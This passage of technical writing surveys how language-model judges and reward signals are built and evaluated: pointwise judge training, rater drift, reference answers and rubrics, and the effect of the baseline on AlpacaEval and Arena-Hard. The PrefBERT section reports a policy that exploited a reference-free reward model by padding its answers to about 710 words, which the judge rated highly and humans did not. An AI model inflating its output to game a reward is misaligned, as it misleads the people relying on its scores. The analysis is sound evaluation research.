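*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train a judge that rates one answer at a time, writing a critique and then a score. For each pair of answers in which people preferred one, the judge evaluates each answer four times without seeing the other. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward of +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. GRPO then makes the judge more likely to write the evaluations that earned higher rewards.

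Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the rejected answer gets 6, 7, 5 and 6, which average 6. The preferred answer's 7 and two 8s earn +1 because they are above that average, and its 6 earns −1. If annotators called the preferred answer "much better", its scores must exceed the rejected answer's average by more than 1 to earn +1, so only the 8s do.

Song and colleagues also tried a reward that grew with the gap between the two answers' scores. The judge kept making its scores more extreme, even when it already ranked the answers correctly, and training collapsed.

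*IRPM* reports that leaving out pairs with weak preferences improved accuracy by about 2 points. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, but the two methods treat such pairs differently. Liu and colleagues' loss distinguishes weak preferences from strong ones, whereas the basic reward in *IRPM* requires the same order whether the preference is weak or strong.

A 32-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 77.2% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 81.8% for the strongest judge that compares answers. Averaging eight ratings of each answer raised the first judge's accuracy to 81.4%, partly because ties fell from 8.2% of pairs to 0.5%. Averaging also helps when scores are bunched together. For the earlier answers that deserve 8.6 and 8.8, eight ratings of each would put them in the right order 79% of the time, compared with 61% for one rating of each.

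Song and colleagues then used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model, whose score on a test of academic knowledge rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. With four ratings per answer, the model scored 56.6%, higher than when it was trained with either of two judges that compare answers. At one rating per answer, a group of eight answers needed 8 ratings, while one of the comparing judges needed 32 comparisons.

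These ratings don't depend on which other answers are in the group, but they don't solve the problem of a group in which every answer is unacceptable. The judge learned only which of two answers to the same prompt should score higher, so its scores, like those of a Bradley-Terry reward model, aren't necessarily comparable between prompts.

### Keeping raters consistent

Ratings from people have a fixed meaning only if the raters share a standard and keep to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expertise, culture, fatigue, instructions and interface design among the things that change human judgments. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of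 prompts. The inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction, so their errors wouldn't have averaged out.

Standards can also drift over time. Raters may become stricter as answers improve, as range-frequency theory predicts. Shared example items help with both problems. Before the main work, all raters grade the same outputs and discuss their differences. In *Value Imprint* (2024), which labelled the human values in a preference dataset, the five researchers first labelled the same 200 items independently to check that they agreed. Repeating some of the shared items in every later batch also reveals drift. If the repeated items' average rating falls from 6.0 to 5.5 while new outputs still average 6.0, the new outputs have probably improved by about half a point. Raters shouldn't know which items are repeats, and the developer has to replace any that raters begin to recognize. The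 same check works for a language-model judge after its provider updates it.

*RMB* (2024) checked language-model judges on a "golden set" of comparisons on which all three human annotators had agreed. Such items are good for catching careless raters, but they are easy, so a rater could pass every one while becoming stricter about answers of middling quality.

Removing disagreements from the data has a similar drawback. *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely. This raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.84. Some of the discarded judgments were surely mistakes, but others may have come from people who wanted something different from an answer. *Diverging Preferences* found disagreement over which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs in another dataset,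 even after excluding pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or none.

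## What changes when the judge is shown a reference answer?

A reference answer can help a judge catch factual errors, such as a claim that ice is half as dense as water. Grading shared examples can make raters more consistent, but it doesn't supply the facts they need to catch such an error. The reference answer also affects what the judge counts as a good answer, in a way that depends on how the developer tells the judge to use it.

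### A key, a target or an example

A developer can use a reference as a *key*, so that the judge only checks whether a candidate's facts or final result agree with it. A reference can also be a *target*, so that the reward grows as the candidate comes to resemble it. Or the developer can attach a score to the reference and use it as an *example*, which fixes one point on the judge's scale. (In *Writing-RL*, the "references" were opponents to beat, which makes them comparison baselines.)

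Suppose the prompt is again "Why does ice float?" and the reference is "Water expands by about 9% as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it." There are three candidates:

- Answer C: "Ice floats because freezing makes water expand by 9%."
- Answer D repeats the reference word for word, except that it says 90%.
- Answer E: "Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in ice in an open lattice, so the same molecules take up about 10% more room."

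| | Agrees with the key | Words shared with the reference | Score if the reference is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | Yes | 4 of 18 | 5 |
| Answer D | No | 17 of 18 | 2 |
| Answer E | No | 4 of 18 | 8 |

A judge that uses the reference as a strict key accepts only C, because D and E give the wrong figure. A judge that scores answers by their resemblance to the reference prefers D, the worst of the three. In the last column, the developer has told the judge that the reference deserves 6 out of 10 because it doesn't explain why water expands. Answer E does explain it, so a judge might score it highest despite its slightly inaccurate figure.

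A few graded examples can bring a judge's grades closer to those of human assessors. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs, written by a language model, that grade the relevance of search results. Sixteen human-graded passages per topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17, on a measure where 1 is perfect. More than half of that gain came from the first four passages, one for each grade. The examples also removed most of the programs' bias toward high grades, probably because they showed where the assessors drew the lines between grades, which the written guidelines hadn't made clear.

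### Checking answers against a key

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) provided early evidence for giving the judge a reference to use as an answer key. GPT-4 compared two weak chatbots' answers to 10 math questions, in both orders, and accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. That fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and to 3 when it saw a reference. GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to problems it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was shown misled it.

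Twenty judgments are too few for a reliable error rate. MT-Bench's references also came from GPT-4 itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) checked the references for 40 math and reasoning questions and found that 15 had wrong answers or invalid reasoning.

They corrected the references and added 160 finance questions, for which professionals wrote the answers. Experts then graded 1,200 responses from six models, five of which also acted as judges. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It separates the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

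| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Choosing from a pair, answered correctly | Choosing from a pair, got wrong | Grading one response, answered correctly | Grading one response, got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o was poor at judging responses to questions it couldn't answer itself. Using its own answers as references didn't help on those questions, because the answers were wrong. When grading a single response, the other four judges also gained far more from expert references on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. Three of them showed the same pattern when choosing between two responses, but Yi 1.5 34B gained about equally on both kinds of question. Judges were also more likely to accept their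 own incorrect responses than other models', especially when they had no reference or had written it themselves.

### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the references for questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across the five judges, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with the reference for a different question, and 0.21 with an expert reference that someone had edited to contain a mistake. Whether a reference was correct therefore mattered more than who wrote it, and judges agreed with the experts less when given a subtly wrong reference than when given none.

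A judge that follows a wrong reference answer should reject correct answers, so the 0.21 figure partly reflects judges following their instructions. Sometimes, though, a judge detected the error and overruled the reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this overruling directly. They replaced the correct answers to factual questions with other names or terms and asked 13 judges to grade by the reference provided, true or not. These are some of the results on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

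| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the failures. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement matched a judge's own mistaken belief, and it fell less for facts that change quickly. More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2.

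GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on each of the four sets of questions. Following the reference so closely is useful when the reference is more recent than the judge's knowledge. But it also makes a mistake in the reference more likely to end up in the reward, so checking references matters more with such a judge. The questions had short factual answers, and GPT-5 might treat a long reference differently.

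### References from a stronger model

Expert references are expensive. Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions and answers took about an hour each to write and check. Developers often have a stronger model write the references instead. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 weaker judges references written by GPT-4o, asked them to choose the better of two outputs, and compared their choices with people's preferences.

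Just adding the reference to an existing prompt raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0%. A prompt that explained how to use the reference reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without one. Telling the judge to choose the output more like the reference worked almost as well, at 77.7%. This probably worked because GPT-4o's reference answers were usually better than both candidates.

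Shi and colleagues emphasize that weak judges benefit most, citing Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy rose from 60.1% to 77.5%. But most of that rise came from the new prompt, which raised accuracy to 72.3% without a reference. The reference barely helped Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy went from 85.6% to 85.9%.

### Rewarding resemblance

The simplest way to train on references is to reward outputs that resemble them. ROUGE, an old measure from summarization research, counts shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares embeddings. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a learned measure, PrefBERT. This small model, trained on about 19,000 rated answers, reads a reference and an answer and predicts the answer's rating from 1 to 5.

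They then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions and follow instructions. GPT-4 rated its answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated a smaller sample without knowing which model had written each answer:

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Researchers' rating | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
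| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model without a reference | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Training with the reward model that had no reference made the policy write as much as possible. GPT-4 rated the long answers highly but the researchers did not, which makes this a clear case of inflation. PrefBERT mostly avoided it. The researchers' overall rating for PrefBERT, 3.36, must contain an error because it is lower than the rating on each of the three datasets in the sample (3.5 to 3.6). PrefBERT's real advantage may therefore be larger.

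Shi and colleagues also found that a judge works better than simple resemblance. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. The model then wrote five answers to each instruction and compared every pair itself, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. DPO trained it to prefer the best of the five to the worst. These are its scores on two chatbot benchmarks:

| Signal used to choose the best and worst answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
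|---|---|---|
| No DPO, only fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| The model's own judgment, without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| The model's own judgment, with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| A separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |

Showing the judge a reference answer added about 5 points on each benchmark, but most of the gain over fine-tuning came from the model's judgment alone. With a reference, the model did about as well as it did with a separate reward model, which normally requires preference data.

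### Turning references into rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model turn each reference into a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria that a good answer should meet. One version of the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. In another version, which generally worked better, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating.

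They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a reference | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

HealthBench grades answers with physician-written rubrics, so it may favor models trained on rubrics. On multiple-choice science questions, which are graded without rubrics, the advantage of training on rubrics over ratings with a reference was small.

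### Adding the reference to the group

A reference can also change the reward without being shown to a judge. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models for long-form writing without a judge. The reward is higher when a copy of the model, fine-tuned on good writing, assigns a high probability to the output's words. Used alone, this reward leads to safe, repetitive prose. The researchers therefore add a bonus for words that fine-tuning made more probable, and shrink that bonus for words that are already almost certain.

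For each prompt, the algorithm scores the dataset's reference text in the same way and adds it to the group of outputs before calculating the mean and standard deviation. In the earlier GRPO example, four outputs scored 1, 3, 4 and 8. The output that scored 4 was average, so its advantage was zero. If a reference scoring 9 joins the group, the mean rises from 4 to 5. The advantage of the output that scored 4 falls to −0.33, and the advantage of the output that scored 8 falls from 1.57 to 0.99.

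The reference also gives the group an outside standard. If all four outputs scored 4, GRPO would normally learn nothing from them. With the reference in the group, each gets an advantage of −0.5, so training makes all of them less likely.

Wang and colleagues say that including the reference raises the mean, but this is true only if the reference scores above the group's average. It may not when the reward depends on a model's probabilities, because a model often assigns higher probability to its own prose than to someone else's. In the example, a reference that scored 2 would lower the mean to 3.6 and give the output that scored 4 a positive advantage.

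The measured benefit of showing the judge a reference answer is small. Leaving it out lowered seven of nine benchmark scores, raised the other two slightly, and reduced the average from 75.9 to 75.2. Almost half of the total drop came from one benchmark of open-ended questions.

### Good answers that a reference misses

Any single reference can lead a judge to undervalue good answers that take another approach. PrefBERT is especially prone to this error because its input includes the reference and the answer but not the prompt. If the prompt asks for a poem about winter and the reference describes snow, nothing in that input shows that a poem about short days would also fit.

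Several references would help, but the developer has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a distinctive poem scores 0.9 for resemblance to one reference and 0.2 for resemblance to another, while a bland poem scores 0.6 on both. Averaging the scores favors the bland poem, 0.6 to 0.55. Using only the closest match favors the distinctive poem, 0.9 to 0.6, but it also gives a poor answer more chances to match a faulty reference.

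RevisEval (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the reference to each answer. A language model revises the candidate answer, and the judge uses the revised version as the reference, so the reference takes the same approach as the candidate. But it can reveal a false density in an answer about ice only if the revising model can supply the correct figure.

Rubrics also allow for different approaches, and they can reward an answer for going beyond the reference. One of Gunjal and colleagues' reference answers states only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but its rubric also gives credit for an explanation based on polarity. The model that writes the rubric makes such additions, and they need checking. The same rubric gives credit for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a word from the question that is apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

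Rubrics can also copy a reference's mistakes. Another reference recommends giving a patient about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. If the dose were wrong, every answer with the correct dose would lose credit.

Even if the criteria specify the right dose, their weighted sum can favor an answer that gives the wrong one. Gunjal and colleagues weight essential criteria at 1, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid at 0.9. An answer that gives the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria gets a reward of 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but leaves out the calculation steps and the patient's test results gets 0.74. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion.

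### Can a policy surpass its references?

An answer that is better than the reference gets no extra credit if the judge uses the reference as an answer key, and it loses credit for being different if the judge uses the reference as a target. Shi and colleagues' prompt instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This instruction helps reduce padding but also penalizes useful additions.

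The limit probably didn't matter in their experiment, because the trained model never became as good as the model that wrote its references. It scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 84.8 for DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references.

The PrefBERT experiment comes closer to testing the limit. Fine-tuning on the references made the model much worse, so many of them were probably worse than what the model already wrote. Some were casual Reddit posts. Training with PrefBERT on the same references still improved the model. PrefBERT had learned to predict quality ratings rather than measure overlap, which may be why weak references did so little damage.

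### Which tasks benefit from a reference?

References help most on questions that have a settled answer the judge can't work out alone. Expert references made the largest difference on such questions in Krumdick and colleagues' set of finance and math problems. Shi and colleagues found that training with references substantially helped both of the models they trained in coding and math. In creative tasks, it helped Llama considerably but Qwen less.

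Developers can use references as answer keys only for tasks with a settled correct answer, and use rubrics elsewhere. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining the two kinds of reward this way did better than either alone. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) divides tasks in the same way but uses references the model generates itself. If a program can check the answer, the policy is rewarded for agreeing with the reference. For other tasks, the model turns the reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria.

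The references a model writes for itself may be wrong on the questions where it most needs a correct one, as GPT-4o's were. Before training, a developer can have the judge answer a sample of the prompts and ask experts to mark the answers. Checked references are worth paying for on the kinds of question the judge gets wrong.

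## How much do benchmark results depend on the model chosen as baseline?

Many benchmarks compare every model with a single baseline model and report the win rate. Changing the baseline changes the scores and can also change the models' ranking, especially when the models are close in quality or when the baseline is much better or worse than all of them.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge sees the evaluated model's answer and the baseline's answer in random order, and gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline would score 50% against itself.

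AlpacaEval's first baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On an early leaderboard on the Python package site PyPI, GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%, which left little room for better models to score higher. AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4 at 23.6% on the new version. The new baseline separated strong models better but crowded weak ones together. Alpaca-7B fell from 26.5% to 2.6%, and several other early models scored between about 2% and 4%.

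*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts selected from 200,000 that people had sent to the public site Chatbot Arena. A judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, originally GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, making 1,000 judgments per model, and each time chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the judgments into win rates against the baseline.

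Arena-Hard 2.0 has new prompts and new baselines. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results against o3-mini on 500 difficult prompts, mostly about coding and math, and against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing. OpenAI's o3 already scores 86.8% on the first set and 92.4% on the second, so these baselines are also becoming too weak to separate the strongest models. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, AlpacaEval's official leaderboard has not been updated since December 2024.

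### A long-winded baseline

Scores depend on the baseline's style as well as its quality. GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval were about 1.5 times as long as GPT-4's, and the judge favored long answers, so models that wrote briefly lost comparisons partly because of length. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed and compared the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

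They corrected for length with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi\tanh(\Delta) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

$\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the model and the baseline, and $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, divided by its standard deviation. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting $\Delta$ to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and GPT-4's rose from 23.6% to 38.1%.

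The same regression can predict the leaderboard for any other baseline, because its terms give each model a score on each instruction. But it assumes that these scores determine every win probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Testing whether the judge's real preferences fit that assumption requires running the comparisons, since the predicted leaderboard takes it for granted.

### Twenty-two baselines

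*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) took answers from 22 models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 and had five judges compare every pair of models on every prompt. There are 231 pairs, so each judge made 173,250 comparisons, for a total of 866,250.

The researchers then used each model in turn as the baseline and ranked the models by their results against it. They compared each ranking with one based on the same judge's comparisons of all pairs and with one based on human votes on Chatbot Arena. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

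These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column gives the share of informative samples, a measure of how often a baseline separates two other models:

| Baseline | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking | Informative samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
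| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |

Agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the baseline to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. This means the ranking with o3 put about 66% of model pairs in the same order as people did, and the ranking with Qwen3 32B about 79%.

The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. It beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts give little information about which rivals are better than others. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, had the opposite problem of often losing to all its rivals. Mid-ranked models generally made the best baselines. The result for o3 is the most secure, because it was the worst baseline with all five judges, whichever ranking the researchers used as the standard.

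Other models fit the pattern less well. Qwen3 235B A22B was the third-worst baseline by agreement with the all-pairs ranking but the second-best by agreement with people. The all-pairs ranking agreed with people at only 0.495, barely above the average of 0.480 for a single baseline. A baseline that agrees with people more than the all-pairs ranking does is probably partly lucky, so the figures don't show that Qwen3 32B is a better choice than, say, Gemma 3 27B.

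Don-Yehiya and colleagues also conclude that choosing a baseline matters about as much as choosing a judge. They compare the best and worst of 22 baselines with the best and worst of five judges, which exaggerates the effect of the baseline because a larger set usually contains more extreme members. Standard deviations are a fairer comparison, and they support the conclusion. The standard deviation of agreement with people was 0.04 to 0.07 across baselines, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across judges.

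The result also held in a test of 11 models on AlpacaEval. The baselines whose rankings agreed best with the all-pairs ranking, at 0.964, were two models of middling strength, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as its baseline, scored 0.782, and only the much weaker Falcon 40B did worse, at 0.600. Arena-Hard 2.0's baseline for difficult prompts, o3-mini, was a better choice, with the highest share of informative samples of all 22 models.

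### Informative samples

A prompt is informative about two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate a baseline's share of informative samples as the fraction of prompts that are informative about a pair of models, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose a judge compares 21 models with a baseline and can only declare a win or a loss. If the baseline beats all 21 on some prompt, none of the 210 pairs of models get different verdicts. If it beats 18 and loses to three, 18 × 3 = 54 pairs do. If it beats 10 and loses to 11, 110 pairs do, which is the maximum, or about 52%. Even an ideal baseline therefore leaves nearly half the pairs with the same verdict on any one prompt. Arena-Hard's five verdicts help because two models can lose by different margins, which is how o3-mini reached 61.1%.

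Under Bradley-Terry, a poorly chosen baseline wastes prompts but doesn't favor either model. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that models A and B beat the baseline on a prompt, and suppose the two verdicts are independent. When exactly one of them wins, the odds that it is A are

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)} = e^{r_A-r_B}$$

The baseline's score cancels out, leaving the odds that A would beat B in a direct comparison. The baseline therefore affects only how often an informative prompt comes up.

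The number of prompts a benchmark needs depends on what share of them are informative. Suppose A gets the better verdict on 55% of informative prompts and B on 45%. Detecting this difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes 617 informative prompts. With o3-mini as the baseline, 61% of prompts are informative, so the benchmark needs about 1,012 prompts in total. With o3, it needs 1,372. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 prompts, which is too few with either baseline. It has enough to detect larger differences, such as a 60% to 40% split, which takes 251 prompts with o3-mini and 341 with o3.

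The figure for o3 is probably too low for an ordinary leaderboard because it counts narrow and clear losses as different verdicts. The researchers merged the two when they ranked the models, as many leaderboards do. The 500 or so prompts where o3 beat every other model add almost no information to a ranking by wins and losses, so the ranking has to rely on the other 250.

That may explain why, with about 600 prompts, rankings based on the average baseline matched human judgments about as well as the all-pairs ranking did, while rankings with o3 as the baseline still matched them far less well even at 750.

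A developer can spot a bad baseline with little data. In another test, the researchers estimated each baseline's share of informative samples from only 10 prompts and at least three models. The estimates correlated with the full results at 0.86 or more, and reliably placed the strongest and weakest models near the bottom. However, which models count as middling depends on the models being compared, so as models improve, the best baseline will be a stronger model too.

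### Intransitive judges

The calculation above assumed Bradley-Terry, which fails when a judge's preferences are intransitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used four sets of three models and checked, for each instruction, whether the judge's three verdicts were consistent with one another.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the verdicts were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when all three models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% for every set of three models. Picking the winner of each pair at random would produce intransitive verdicts 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were not much more consistent than chance. On more than 96% of instructions, its preference in at least one comparison depended on which answer came first.

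Both judges are old, but newer measurements still find intransitive verdicts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found them in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found lower average rates, 0.8% to 4.1%, for four smaller or older judges. But between 33% and 50% of the documents in that test had at least one cycle, and on the worst document nearly a third of all sets of three outputs formed cycles. The cycles were concentrated where the outputs differed only subtly. None of these judges is among the strongest models at the end of 2026, whose rates may differ.

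*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it isn't comparable with the others. Yu and colleagues count every answer that belongs to a group linked by a cycle, and treat a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie that links both ways. One long cycle can therefore include most of the answers to a question, even if few sets of three answers form a cycle.

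Better scoring can reduce intransitivity. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues lowered the rate of inconsistencies among sets of five answers by 11 to 37 percentage points, depending on the judge.

Cycles on individual instructions mostly disappear when a benchmark averages over hundreds of instructions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no cycles in the models' overall win rates when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders, but a few when it judged each pair in only one, randomly chosen order. Smaller departures from Bradley-Terry remained. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

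Rankings can change without any cycle, as they did in the earlier example with X, Y, P and Q. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank with every baseline. On average, 61% kept the same rank between any two baselines. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because swapping two neighbors with nearly equal scores changes both of their ranks.

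Some rank changes have nothing to do with the baseline. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) ran the Arena-Hard 2.0 test three times with the same answers, judge and baseline. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models. Its score moved by only about a point, but several other models were within two points of it.

### What a round robin adds

In a round robin, every model is compared with every other, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single baseline. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons and compared the resulting ranking with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. With length control, Kendall's tau with the Arena ranking was 86.3% for the round robin, up from 82.1% for ordinary AlpacaEval.

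Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tau of 82.1% means that AlpacaEval ranked 17 pairs in the opposite order to people, and the round robin ranked 13 that way. On this benchmark, correcting for the judge's known length bias made a far bigger difference than removing the fixed baseline. Without the length correction, AlpacaEval ranked 35 pairs in the opposite order to people, and the round robin ranked 30 that way.

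Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest the same. Ranking models by comparing all pairs agreed with people only slightly better than using a single baseline did on average, so most of the benefit of comparing all pairs may come from not depending on a baseline as poor as o3.

A round robin of 20 models needs 190 comparisons per instruction, while a single baseline needs 19. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by matching each new model only with opponents close to its current estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about five matches instead of one with every model, and the resulting ranking agreed with human judgments almost as well as the full round robin did.

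### Human professionals as the baseline

Some newer benchmarks use human work as the baseline. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

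OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, from September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

A stored piece of human work doesn't become obsolete as a baseline when a laboratory releases a new model. If the projects and the evaluators' standards have stayed the same, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% reflects an improvement in the agents, whereas GPT-4's fall from 95.3% to 23.6% on AlpacaEval reflected a new baseline and a new judge. Matching a professional's work also has a meaning outside the benchmark that beating text-davinci-003 lacks, because a client might accept the work.

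Both benchmarks count ties as wins for the model, however, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the model and the professionals are equal. Suppose a model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%. It does as well as the professionals but scores 60%. A model whose work was always judged as good as theirs would score 100% on these benchmarks, compared with 50% on AlpacaEval.

Human baselines also separate agents poorly when the agents almost always fail or almost always succeed against them. If two agents each succeed on 2.5% of projects, independently of each other, their verdicts differ on only about 5% of projects. In 2025, human professionals were therefore an even less informative baseline for comparing agents than o3 was for comparing chatbots. The index now separates agents well, since two agents with success rates of 41% and 21% would get different verdicts on about 45% of projects.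 If both rates rose to 97.5%, that share would fall back to about 5%.

By then, the index would no longer show how far an agent's work surpassed the professional's, or whether one agent was still improving faster than another. Evaluators could compare the agents with each other instead. Alternatively, the developers could add harder projects or use the work of better professionals, but the new scores would not be comparable with older ones.

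### Choosing between training methods and checkpoints

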